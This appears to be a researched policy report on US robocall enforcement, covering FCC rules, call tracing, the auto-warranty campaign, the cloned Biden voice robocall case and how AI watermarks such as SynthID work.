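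- **April, customers:** originating providers would have to obtain identifying information from new and renewing customers, verify it, keep it and later check it again. The FCC asked what information to require and how to make penalties proportionate to the harm.
- **May, upstream providers and signatures:** companies would have to collect and verify detailed information about those that send them calls, monitor the traffic, and refuse any company that is, or is likely to be, a source of illegal calls. The FCC also proposed to write the criteria for A, B and C into its own rules, remove some exemptions from signing, and increase oversight by the Governance Authority.
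- **July, the database:** the FCC proposed stricter filing requirements, better tools for removing companies, and measures to keep removed companies from returning.

These measures are being taken together because each part of the system relies on the others. In its May proposal, the FCC observed that tracebacks work only if companies respond to them, that signatures depend on companies choosing the proper grade, and that customer checks depend on companies taking them seriously. It quoted an industry comment that bad actors exploit the points with the weakest protections. Robocallers will therefore look for a phone company that does not check its customers carefully, even if all the others do.

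New phone companies are also easy to start. The Industry Traceback Group's 2024 tracebacks identified 714 companies, 275 of which (39%) had never appeared in a traceback before. Some of these may have been established companies that had escaped notice, but the FCC suggests that the growth in numbers may reflect how easily someone can start an internet phone company or a reseller. Some operate with rented servers, online sign-ups and virtual offices.

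A removed company may not file again without the FCC's permission, but the FCC can enforce that only if it recognises the company when it comes back. Three of the companies in the August order, Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream, have database filings dated 11 April 2024 with consecutive file numbers, a small example of what the FCC might look for. The FCC draws no conclusion from this, and the companies may just have used the same filing agent. Still, its July proposal raises questions about related companies and third parties who file on others' behalf.

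All three documents are proposals and bind nobody until the FCC adopts final rules. A bill introduced in the House, H.R. 6152, would go further by making phone companies post a bond before doing business. The bond would give insurers a reason to examine the companies and would provide some money to collect if a company broke the rules.

### Access to phone numbers

The FCC has moved faster on access to phone numbers, where it has adopted rules rather than only proposing them. Signing caller ID makes it harder to display someone else's number, but a robocaller can instead obtain real ones. The FCC said in December 2025 that bad actors were known to obtain numbers in bulk to evade robocall protections. When recipients start blocking one number, the caller can switch to the next.

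Some internet phone companies are authorised to obtain numbers directly rather than through another carrier. The FCC had already required new applicants for this access to make certifications about robocalls and disclose their owners, but companies authorised before 8 August 2024 did not have to. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) extended both requirements to them.

The FCC went further in November 2026. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* describes new national security certifications and a stricter authorisation process, which apply to new applicants and to companies that already have access. Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, reported that the FCC also voted on 19 November to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access. The FCC presented that ban as a measure against both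 robocalls and Chinese espionage. It probably does more against espionage, because banning three large, well-known companies does little to identify the small ones that keep appearing in tracebacks.

A company that loses its authorisation may still hold blocks of numbers. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Imposes New Requirements on VoIP Service Providers with Direct Access* (2025) notes that the FCC asked in December 2025 whether and how it could take them back.

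## What tracing did to illegal robocalls

In the first three months of 2021, one group of companies placed about 5.19 billion robocalls to 550 million US phone numbers, an average of more than nine calls per number. The recordings offered to extend the listener's car warranty, which the callers had no power to do. Anyone who pressed 1 reached an operator, who passed likely buyers to companies that sold new service contracts and paid commission. The campaign was more than 50 times the size of Abramovich's. It collapsed in 2022, after investigators traced the calls. Regulators and industry lawyers cite the collapse as evidence that enforcement based on tracing works.

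### The auto warranty campaign

Roy Cox Jr. and Aaron Michael Jones, who both lived in California, were two of the central figures, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023). Federal courts had already banned Cox from telemarketing in 2013 and Jones in 2017. They kept telemarketing through a network of companies in the United States, Panama and Hungary, including Sumco Panama. Their calls displayed more than a million numbers, usually with the recipient's own area code, so blocking one number stopped few of the calls.

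Investigators needed records from several kinds of companies to connect the calls to the two men. The Industry Traceback Group supplied its traces in response to a subpoena, but those alone would have led only to phone companies. Phone companies handed over chat messages and lists of the numbers they had sold to the operation. Bank records showed money moving among the companies, some of it to Cox and some to a company that Jones's wife owned.

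On 7 July 2022 the FCC's *Robocall Enforcement Notice to All U.S.-Based Voice Service Providers* (2022) named eight of those phone companies that had appeared in the traces and told all other providers that they were free to refuse the eight companies' calls. The FCC gave each of the eight 48 hours to report what it had done to stop the traffic. The same day, the Ohio Attorney General announced a lawsuit against the operation, alleging that it had at times made more than 77 million calls a day.

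Four of the eight phone companies (Fugle Telecom, Geist Telecom, Mobi Telecom and Virtual Telecom) were part of the operation, and the FCC later fined them along with the rest of it. Requiring a phone company to know its customers is useless when the company and the customer are the same people, so companies further along the route had to block the calls. None of the eight replied. On 21 July the FCC (2022) ordered every US phone company to stop carrying the operation's calls or report regularly on what it was doing about them.

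| Date | Event | Warranty calls a day, by YouMail's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before November 2021 | | Nearly 30 million |
| June 2022 | | About 5 million |
| 7 July 2022 | Letters to eight companies, permission to block, Ohio lawsuit | |
| 18 July 2022 | | Under 1 million |
| 21 July 2022 | Order to all US phone companies | |

### What caused the fall

Kevin Rupy is a telecommunications lawyer who helped build the Industry Traceback Group and now advises clients on illegal robocalls. In *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026), he told Congress that the FCC's letters and order cut the calls by 80% "within a mere 24 hours of their issuance". The dates in his source, the FCC's forfeiture order, don't support this. The FCC cites a YouMail analysis that found a drop of about 80% by 20 July, 13 days after the letters and one day before the order he credited, so that order can't have caused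 the drop.

Most of the fall may have come before the 80% drop, which was from 5 million calls a day to under 1 million. The National Interest's *Is the Government Winning Its War Against Robocalls?* quotes the YouMail analysis and is the source of the daily figures in the table. The calls had already fallen by 25 million a day between November 2021 and June 2022, before the FCC acted publicly. YouMail credited "industry-wide mitigation" for the earlier fall.

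*Car warranty robocalls plummeted in late 2022* (2022), by the rival company Robokiller, puts the June total at nearly a billion calls, or about 33 million a day, which is more than six times YouMail's figure and hardly lower than the year before. Robokiller estimates that the calls fell 43% in July, fell substantially again in August, and numbered only about 7 million in all of September. On these figures, nearly all of the fall came after 7 July, but it took two or three months.

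The two companies may have been counting different things. YouMail said its 30 million calls were those getting past the phone companies' filters, so the early fall in its figures could reflect better filtering rather than fewer attempts. Robokiller may have counted more of the attempts. A third company, Hiya (2022), recorded a fall from more than 25,000 reports of warranty calls a day to fewer than 2,000 over the year to mid-September. All three companies sell protection against unwanted calls, and they agree that this campaign had almost ended by the autumn. The FCC (2023) later claimed a fall of 99%, which matches Robokiller's figures for June to September.

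The measures all came on 7 July, so it is probably impossible to say which mattered most. Techdirt's *FCC, State Action Nets An Amazing 80% Reduction In Auto Warranty Scam* (2022) emphasises the Ohio lawsuit, while TransNexus' *Robocalls down in July* lists the lawsuit, the FCC's letters and the tracebacks as likely contributors. But the lawsuit and the letters both relied on someone first working out where the calls came from.

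The best evidence that targeted action caused the collapse is that other callers kept making warranty calls. YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, said in remarks that Techdirt reprinted that calls from the Cox and Jones operation were "down to near zero", while other callers were still making perhaps 500,000 to a million. If warranty calls had stopped being profitable, the smaller callers should have given up too. Rupy mentions that timeshare and holiday calls similarly fell by half in 2017 after the FCC acted against Abramovich, and that health insurance calls fell 60% in 2019 after the FTC acted. A few large operations seem to produce much of the traffic in each type of scam, which makes tracing them worthwhile.

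The fine could not have contributed to the collapse, because the FCC proposed it five months later, in December 2022. The FCC received neither money nor a reply, and in August 2023 it imposed the full $299,997,000, the largest fine in its history. This was $9,000 for each of 33,333 calls in a random sample, or less than six cents for each call the operation had made in the three months. The FCC referred the debt to the Justice Department on 21 September 2023, and the case was still on its list of referrals in December 2025.

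The prospects for collecting the FCC's robocall fines are poor. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Justice Department actively pursued two of the nine fines that the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023, and that it often can't find the people who owe the money. The FTC has had more success. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), violators have paid nearly $400 million since the Do Not Call Registry began.

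Regulators had identified Cox nine years before the collapse and Jones five years before it, and court orders had not stopped either. The calls ended when phone companies refused to carry them, or when the operators saw that the companies were about to refuse.

### Complaints and call volumes

One campaign can collapse while the total number of illegal calls stays the same. Bercu, whose employer USTelecom represents phone companies, argued in June 2025 that the total had fallen too. By his figures, robocall complaints to the FTC were down more than 70% and complaints to the FCC about unwanted calls were down more than 77% from their peaks.

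Complaints did fall, but the percentages are probably too high. Complaints to the FCC peaked at a little over 230,000 in 2018, so a 77% fall would leave about 53,000. Yet in 2024 the FCC received 73,028 complaints about sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry alone. The 2025 figure may have covered only the months before Bercu testified. The FTC received more than 2.6 million Do Not Call complaints in fiscal 2025, up from the year before, and most of them concerned robocalls. At least 1.3 million complaints were therefore about robocalls, compared with 4.5 million in 2017, so the fall was at most 71%.

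Complaints also measure calls only indirectly. Calls that phone companies block produce no complaints, and people may stop complaining if they see no result. Even so, according to Orrick, the FTC credits enforcement for the decline, particularly its cases against internet phone companies and the makers of dialling software.

Complaints to the FCC about deceptive caller ID fell from 57,075 in 2021 to 29,180 in 2024, a more specific sign of progress. They continued to fall in 2024 even as complaints about calls to numbers on the Registry rose 26% and complaints in the category that includes prerecorded calls rose 7%. One would expect this pattern if signing had made it harder to display a false number without stopping the calls.

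Four months after Bercu's testimony, *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, found that unwanted robocalls were at a six-year high. This appears to contradict Bercu's conclusion, although both used YouMail's data.

| | Bercu | Murray and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls counted | Scam calls | Scam and telemarketing calls |
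| Period | 2025 to date | Monthly average, January to September 2025 |
| Compared with | The worst month, March 2021 | Averages for earlier years, back to 2019 |
| Result | About 50% lower | 2.56 billion a month, up from 2.14 billion in 2024 |

Both findings can be true if scam calls fell while telemarketing grew. Each side chose a comparison that suited its case. Almost any later month would be an improvement on the worst one on record, and the six-year high was only slightly above the 2019 average. Some recipients of telemarketing calls have agreed to receive them, but many have not. At most, the two sets of figures support the conclusion that there was less outright fraud by robocall in 2025 than at the 2021 peak, but no fewer unwanted robocalls than before the TRACED Act.

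Call volumes have since fallen from their six-year high. YouMail estimated that there were 2.13 billion scam and telemarketing calls in July 2026, 17% below the 2025 average and about the same as in 2024 (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). All robocalls, including legal reminders and notifications, came to 4.35 billion. The total for the previous twelve months was 48.7 billion, the lowest for any such period since September 2022 but still slightly more than YouMail's 47.8 billion for 2018, before the TRACED Act.

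The monthly figures also suggest that the effect of a crackdown fades within a year. Call volumes reached a low in October 2025, two months after the FCC removed nearly 1,400 phone companies from its register. They then rose by more than 15%, and by July 2026 they were back to about their level in July 2025, just before the removals. The timing may be a coincidence, and most of those companies were removed for faulty filings. But the Congressional Research Service says that robocall numbers often fall when the authorities stop a major scam or introduce a new measure, then rebound as callers find a way around it.

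Some of the activity has moved to other channels. Americans received about 7 billion automated texts in 2021 and 19 billion in 2024, according to PIRG figures in CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* (2025). The texts carry no STIR/SHAKEN signature because the FCC decided the technology for authenticating them was not ready. Meanwhile, reported losses from scams that began with a phone call rose 16% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

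### How robocallers adapted

Since 2020, robocallers have had to worry about being traced and losing a phone company. Many have responded by using disposable companies and identities. Bercu described networks of shell companies that sign up with US phone companies under misleading credentials, send their calls, and reappear under another name when detected. Rupy quotes traceback group figures showing that tracebacks now turn up an average of 30 or more new phone companies a month, up from 23 in 2024.

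The FCC can't remove companies as fast as the traceback group finds new ones if it has to build a case against each. It sent the phone company Belthrough a notice about suspected illegal calls in September 2025, an initial order in February 2026 and a final order in March. Belthrough kept transmitting suspicious calls that impersonated banks and internet providers, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). Six months is fast by the FCC's standards, but the traceback group would have come across about 180 new companies in that time.

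Other offenders use someone else's identity. Some filings in the FCC's register were made in the names of real companies that had not submitted them. Criminals also break into the phone systems of ordinary businesses to place calls. A trace of such a call can be accurate at every step and still lead to the hacked business rather than the criminal. The call's signature does not reliably expose the problem either. The traceback group found about 45 cases in which spoofed calls from compromised calling platforms carried an A-level attestation.

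SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile SIM cards, cause a similar problem. Calls from one box usually look to a phone company like calls from thousands of separate mobile customers, and they bypass the STIR/SHAKEN checks. The Industry Traceback Group traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes in 2024, including bank and parcel delivery scams and calls aimed at Mandarin speakers. It cautions that this number reflects its decision to look for SIM boxes, not their share of scam calls.

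SIM boxes cost offenders more than internet calling, and someone usually has to be in the United States to look after them. Bercu called that person "someone we can more easily put in handcuffs". The traceback group and the large mobile carriers set up a task force to find the boxes, and USTelecom has reported a decline in illegal calls from them. If so, the system did some good even where it failed to stop the calls, because it pushed offenders towards a more expensive and riskier method.

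Mass callers can keep calling by spreading their calls over many real numbers and using each only once or twice. In July 2026, one campaign told people they qualified for personal loans, often as large as $45,000, that they had never applied for. ConsumerAffairs reports that the campaign made more than 40 million calls from thousands of numbers.

Fraudsters' most serious adaptation is to make fewer calls. They increasingly use live callers and stolen data to pursue chosen victims, for example by posing as the fraud department of the victim's bank. AI voice tools that pause, laugh and apologise can automate some of these conversations. Tracing is less efficient against this fraud than against a mass campaign, because tracing a targeted call may expose only that caller's attempts on a handful of people.

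### Callers abroad and companies at home

Fewer than 10% of recent tracebacks involved calls originating abroad, according to the group's figures in Rupy's testimony. This is surprising because the Congressional Research Service cites research indicating that a significant proportion of illegal robocalls, perhaps most, come from overseas.

"Originate" probably means different things in the two statements. A traceback ends at the phone company where the call began. If a scammer in another country buys service from a US internet phone company, or has an accomplice run a SIM box in the United States, the trace will show the call beginning in the United States. Frankel's robocallers in India were such customers. The traceback group also chooses which calls to trace, so its figures don't come from a random sample of illegal calls.

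If this explanation is right, a caller's location matters less than it seems to. An offender abroad still needs a company to connect their calls to the US phone network, and the FCC can usually summon, fine or disconnect that company. US authorities can therefore stop the calls even if they can't identify or reach the offender. But without better customer records, they can't keep the same person from buying service elsewhere the next week.

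The warranty campaign shows that a foreign company can also hide a domestic offender. Three of the companies that placed its calls operated from abroad, and regulators included "Panama" in their name for the operation, but Cox and Jones were in California the whole time.

### Signatures on unwanted calls

Five years after the largest phone companies had to start signing calls, only 48.8% of calls arrive with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (2026). That is the highest share in 20 months. Only 30.8% of calls arrived with an A, well below the 45% that the Congressional Research Service gives, though the two figures may cover different traffic. TransNexus sells signing and robocall-prevention software, and its figures come from calls to the hundreds of phone companies that use its software.

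The gap is mostly among smaller companies. TNS (2026), which sells call analytics to carriers, found that the seven largest carriers signed about 85% of the traffic they exchanged with other carriers, while the rest signed about 20%. Murray and colleagues counted companies instead of calls and found that 44% of the 9,242 in the FCC's register had fully installed the system, down from 47% a year earlier. Their count gives a tiny reseller the same weight as Verizon. The decline may be partly due to more honest filings, because the FCC approved a $10,000 penalty for false ones in January 2025. While half of all calls are unsigned, a phone company would block many legitimate callers if it treated a missing signature as a sign of fraud.

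Among signed calls in TransNexus' data, those with lower grades were more likely to be robocalls. Robocalls made up 1.9% of calls with an A, 6.4% of those with a B and 8.4% of those with a C. But because an A is by far the most common grade, these figures imply that nearly two in five signed robocalls had one.

The grade is least reliable at the companies where robocalls make up the largest share of signed calls. TransNexus found that the ten companies with the largest shares gave an A to 97.4% of all the calls they signed. An A from one of these companies is therefore almost useless to a person deciding whether to answer. The grades were not necessarily false, since callers who rotate through thousands of properly rented numbers may qualify for an A every time.

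Other figures are harder to excuse. TNS reports that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls had an A, though by definition the caller had no right to the number. Some of these came from hacked systems, but the rest suggest that the signing company did not check or did not care. TNS sells a product to carriers who think signatures are not enough, so its choice of statistics is not neutral. But in 2024 the phone industry's own traceback group traced 336 calls signed with an A by a company other than the originating provider, and it identified nine companies that had given an A to calls without appearing anywhere on the route. An investigator can at least identify the company behind each of these signatures and ask how it knew the caller.

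## The cloned Biden voice in the 2024 New Hampshire primary

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It used "malarkey", one of Biden's favourite words, and told voters to "save your vote for the November election". Biden had not recorded the message, and voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

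Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls. Phone-company records led investigators to him within 17 days, and he later admitted it. But a jury acquitted him, and in late 2025 he was still refusing to pay a $6 million fine and $22,500 in damages.

### How Kramer made the calls

According to the FCC's order against Kramer, he emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on the Saturday morning. The acquaintance, a New Orleans magician named Paul Carpenter, sent back two versions of the recording a little over an hour later, made with software from ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voice tools. *Magician Says Dem Operative Hired Him to Make Fake Biden Robocall*, in The Daily Beast, reports that Carpenter later showed NBC News how he had made the recording in under 20 minutes for $1. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

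Kramer also needed a phone number to show on caller ID. He wanted a local one, because people are more likely to answer those, and he wanted it to belong to someone in the campaign to write in Biden, whose name was not on the ballot. He found one in federal election filings. The FCC withholds the owner's name, but CyberScoop identifies her as Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic Party official who was running the write-in campaign.

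Kramer then hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. He supplied the recording, the list of voters, the timing and Sullivan's number. With his permission, the company added a sentence telling people to call that number if they wanted no more calls. Voice Broadcasting made 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 pm. Sullivan's phone began to ring at about 6:17 pm, and she spent the rest of the evening and the next day trying to correct the message. On Monday morning she reported the calls to the state attorney general's office.

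Kramer texted Carpenter a link to a news story that morning and wrote "shhhhhhh". Carpenter said in the civil case that Kramer had told him nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed. Kramer was wrong, because a false caller ID number doesn't alter phone companies' records of who passed them the call.

### How investigators identified him

| Date in 2024 | Source | What investigators or the public learned |
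| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January | Industry Traceback Group | Lingo Telecom put some of the calls onto the public phone network, and had received them from a company called Life |
| 7 February | Life | Voice Broadcasting made the calls, and its client was Kramer |
| 23 February | Carpenter | He made the recording for Kramer |
| 26 February | Kramer | He was responsible for the calls |

The FCC's order cites Life's 7 February subpoena response to identify Kramer as the client. Investigators therefore had his name 16 days before Carpenter's story became public.

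The traceback led only to two phone companies, and investigators identified Kramer from customer records. Life shared owners with Voice Broadcasting and could hand over Kramer's emails containing his instructions. If he had signed up under a false identity, as many robocallers now do, investigators might have found only that identity.

The voice tool's account records seem to have contributed nothing. The FCC cites an audio analysis by Pindrop, a voice-security company, and NBC's interview with Carpenter as evidence that the recording came from ElevenLabs. It cites no records from ElevenLabs. Investigators may have obtained some without citing them, but such records would probably have led to Carpenter, who used the software, not Kramer.

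Carpenter connected Kramer to the making of the recording. Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024) describes screenshots Carpenter shared with reporters, which showed a text from Kramer about the script and a payment from an account in Kramer's father's name. Carpenter, who had thought Kramer worked for Biden, also said that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails.

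It is unclear whether Carpenter forced the confession. Kramer told the Associated Press that he had planned to stay quiet until after the South Carolina primary, which took place the day after NBC's story (Fortune, 2024). If so, Carpenter barely changed the timing. But Kramer's word is the only evidence of this plan, and he had not answered NBC's first requests for comment.

Kramer's admission was most useful as evidence of intent, which the Truth in Caller ID Act requires. Phone records show which number Kramer displayed, but not why he chose it. In an interview with federal and state investigators on 29 February, he called the choice "a deliberate move by me" and said he had expected Sullivan to "blow it up". The FCC relied on that interview throughout its findings on intent.

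### Lingo's false A

By the FCC's count, Lingo originated 3,978 of the calls and signed all of them with an A, the grade that means the phone company has verified the caller's right to use the number. Lingo's customer was Life, which had no connection to Sullivan's number.

The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) traces the false grade to a one-page form from July 2021. Life certified on the form that it would identify its own customers and that it had a verified association with the numbers they used. Lingo gave all of Life's calls an A based on that form alone.

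In February 2024 Lingo told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" given the calls an A, but in March it argued that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The FCC could not tell which explanation was accurate, but decided that a phone company can't use a tick-box form to shift its duty to verify onto a customer. It proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls its staff checked.

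Shortly before the FCC published the notice, Lingo disclosed that it had given A-level attestations to 13,235 calls from Life that displayed the number. That is more than the 9,581 calls Life had reported in total. The FCC had no time to check the new figure, so it left it out of its calculation.

The false grade probably helped the calls get through. The FCC's further claim, that proper customer checks would likely have exposed the hoax, seems optimistic. Lingo already knew its customer, so the accurate grade would have been a B, and the calls might well have gone through with that. By the FCC's count, more than half of the calls did not pass through Lingo. To catch the problem, Lingo would have had to check the numbers that Life's clients wanted to display.

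Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, half the proposed fine, payable in four instalments according to Mondaq. The law firm Mintz (2024) describes the other terms. Lingo must confirm the identity and line of business of every customer and upstream provider from independent records. It may accept traffic only from upstream providers with strong measures against robocalls, and it may give an A only to calls from numbers that Lingo itself supplied to the caller. The last term is stricter than the industry standard, which also allows an A for numbers from other phone companies if there is evidence that the customer has the right to use them. Under this term, Lingo could not have given Kramer's calls an A, whatever Life had certified.

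### The ruling on AI voices

On 8 February 2024, the day after Life named Kramer, the FCC ruled that the 1991 robocall law's restrictions on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* explains that callers who use such voices must follow the law's rules on consent, disclosure and opting out. Much of the press reported this as a new ban. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected in *The government can't stop those AI robocalls, so stay skeptical* that the FCC had only confirmed that an existing rule applied, and that the rule had not stopped ordinary robocalls.

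The ruling changed little for a call like Kramer's, because his message was a recording and the law already restricted recordings, whether the voice was real or cloned. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold a live conversation, where a caller might otherwise argue that nothing was prerecorded.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the FCC based Kramer's fine on the ban on deceptive caller ID, not on the ruling. If Kramer had displayed his own number, he could have used the same cloned voice without violating that ban.

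On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices in calls to mobile phones without getting the prior consent that the rules require. According to *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* (Shepardson, 2026), the group argues that these are not really robocalls, because a person starts each call before an AI agent conducts the interview. The group also wants political speech to be treated the same as calls about deliveries and doctor's appointments.

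Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that granting the request could weaken a major deterrent, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reported that an FCC spokesperson said in October that the agency had no plans to issue an order on it. The request concerns consent, so spoofing a number the way Kramer spoofed Sullivan's would remain illegal even if the FCC granted it.

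### A fine, a trial and a lawsuit

The FCC started with a fine of $1,000 a call, doubled it because Kramer's violation was intentional, egregious and harmful, and applied that rate to 3,000 calls that its staff had verified. At the same rate, a fine for all 9,581 calls would have been about $19 million. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received notice of the proposed fine but offered no defence. The FCC imposed the full $6 million in September 2024. Its chair at the time, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned that the agency would find and penalise anyone planning similar calls.

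The FCC referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department on 3 December 2024. The FCC's total for robocall penalties collected that year was zero, but that figure would not include any payment from Lingo, which had broken a separate rule on signing calls.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony charges of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22. Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer admitted sending the message and testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers argued that the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, so it was a meaningless straw poll and the voter suppression law did not apply. They added that the message never gave Biden's name and that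 Biden was not a declared candidate.

Jurors don't have to explain a verdict, but the offender's identity can't have been the obstacle to conviction. The dispute was over whether his actions met the statute's definition of the crime, so better tracing would not have helped the prosecution.

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting in March 2024. The three companies settled. Free Speech For People's *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters’ Robocall Lawsuit* (2025) records the court's approval of the agreement with Life and Voice Broadcasting in May 2025. Kramer never appeared in the case, so on 21 November 2025 the judge entered a default judgment that awarded the three voters $7,500 each and banned him from running similar schemes nationwide. He told the Associated Press that he would not pay,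 because a jury had already acquitted him, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The voters' lawyers said they would consider further action.

Conditions for attribution were close to ideal in this case. Kramer lived in the United States, used his own name with a US company and left written instructions. In the expected-penalty formula, the chance of attributing the offence was nearly 100%, and the FCC could reach him and fine him. The last step, enforcing the sanction, failed. Someone considering something similar might still hesitate, since Kramer risked decades in prison and had to stand trial. But the only large sum anyone agreed to pay the government came from Lingo, a phone company with a business to protect.

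### The same recording without the phone calls

If Kramer had posted the recording on social media from a throwaway account, neither of the FCC's laws would have applied, because there would have been no robocall and no caller ID to falsify. State election law might have applied, but prosecutors would first have had to identify him.

The platform would have known which account posted the clip, and perhaps the account's email address and internet connection, but not where the poster got the file. If the recording had first circulated in private messages, the first person to post it publicly might have believed it was real. Online platforms have no equivalent of the traceback system.

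The recording offered a second way to find Kramer. Pindrop's analysis pointed to ElevenLabs. If the company had kept records that let it match the clip to a customer, investigators might have reached Carpenter, and then Kramer through their emails and the $150 payment. Investigators did not need those records in the real case, but they might have in this hypothetical one.

If Kramer had avoided the phone network, he could not have sent the message directly to a list of likely Democratic voters or made it appear to come from a local campaigner. To do these things, he had to give instructions to a calling company, and its records identified him.

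Carpenter might still have come forward, since he knew his own work and had kept the messages. But Kramer hardly needed to hire anyone for a job that took 20 minutes and cost $1. If he had made the recording himself with an open-weight voice model, Carpenter would have had nothing to tell reporters, and no voice company would have had an account to search.

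## Google's SynthID and the limits of watermarks

Pindrop connected the fake Biden recording to ElevenLabs by analysing the audio. A watermark should make this kind of connection easier. SynthID is Google's family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. Other companies have begun to adopt it, and InfoQ (2026) lists ElevenLabs among them.

### Hiding a signal in text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. (The examples below treat each token as a word.) Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the sentence "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey" but hardly "sugary", and normally a random number settles which of the likely words the model writes. Anthropic marks the text of its Claude models by changing where that random number comes from:

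1. The model gives each possible next word a probability.
2. Software combines a secret key with the last few words to produce numbers that look random, but that anyone with the key can reproduce.
3. These numbers settle the choice among the likely words.
4. Later, a detector with the key works out the same numbers for each position in a text and measures how well the words agree with them.

Unmarked text matches the watermark's pattern only by chance. The detector needs neither the model nor a copy of the original output. The mark survives copying and pasting because it is in the words themselves.

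The "green list" method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) is simpler than SynthID and easier to calculate with. At each position, the software uses the key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary at random into green and red words, then adds a constant to the model's score for every green word. This makes green words more likely where several words would do, but changes almost nothing where only one will. For example, the title of Newton's *Principia* has to continue with "Mathematica", even if that word is red.

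Suppose a text has *T* words, of which *g* are green, and a share *γ* of the vocabulary is green at each position. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

The numerator is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. If a 200-word text has 130 green words and *γ* is 0.5, chance would produce about 100, give or take 7.07, so *z* is 30/7.07, or 4.24. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. Using that score as the cutoff, a teacher checking 30 essays would be very unlikely to flag one wrongly, but a platform testing a billion human-written texts would wrongly flag about 11,000.

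Shorter texts are much harder to judge. With the same 65% share of green words, a 100-word text reaches a *z* of only 3, and about one unmarked text in 740 scores at least that high. The true error rates may also be higher than the formula predicts. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the *z* test produces more false alarms than expected. The formula treats each word as a separate coin toss, but real text repeats phrases.

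### SynthID's tournament

SynthID's text watermark chooses words by a tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it works. In their experiments, the key and the last four tokens set up a series of scoring functions, each of which gives every word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the tournament has three rounds:

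1. The software draws eight candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. It pairs them at random, and the word with the higher score under the first function wins each pair. Ties are random.
2. The four winners meet in new pairs under the second function.
3. The last two meet under the third function, and the winner becomes the next word of the text.

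The detector averages the scores of all the words in a text. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. When two different words compete in the first round, the winner scores 1 unless both words score 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so winners average 0.75. When both candidates are the same word, the average stays at 0.5. The mark is therefore weak wherever the model has little choice of words, as in much computer code, factual passages and light proofreading.

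Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each extra round adds evidence, but less than the one before. With two candidates per match, the tournament has another advantage over the green list, because each word remains exactly as likely as the model made it when averaged over the random numbers. Google can make the mark stronger by letting more than two words compete in each match, but this somewhat reduces the quality of the text.

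Google tested whether users noticed a difference by serving watermarked text to some users of its Gemini chatbot and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for marked and unmarked text. The experiment covered nearly 20 million responses and found no statistically significant difference, and Google put the watermark into Gemini. This is strong evidence that watermarking does little harm to text quality, but the experiment did not test whether the watermark survives editing or a deliberate attack.

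Better models may also be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which leaves the tournament fewer plausible words to choose from.

### Images, audio and video

For images, Google adds the mark after the picture is finished. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes an encoder that alters the picture imperceptibly and a matching decoder that looks for the alteration. The method works with any image generator. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the mark sits in the pixels of images and video and in the frequencies of audio. It can therefore survive a screenshot or a re-save, either of which would discard information attached to the file.

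In Google's own tests, a version of the image watermark for outside partners was still detectable in 99.72% of cases under the worst alterations tried, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. The detector was set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 false alarms per million unmarked images. Google's public detector may use a stricter setting, but its documentation gives no error rates, only a statement that false alarms happen in very rare cases.

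### Who marks and who can check

*Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio by October 2026. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* gives a figure of just over 100 billion images and videos in May, so Google marked nearly half of them in less than five months.

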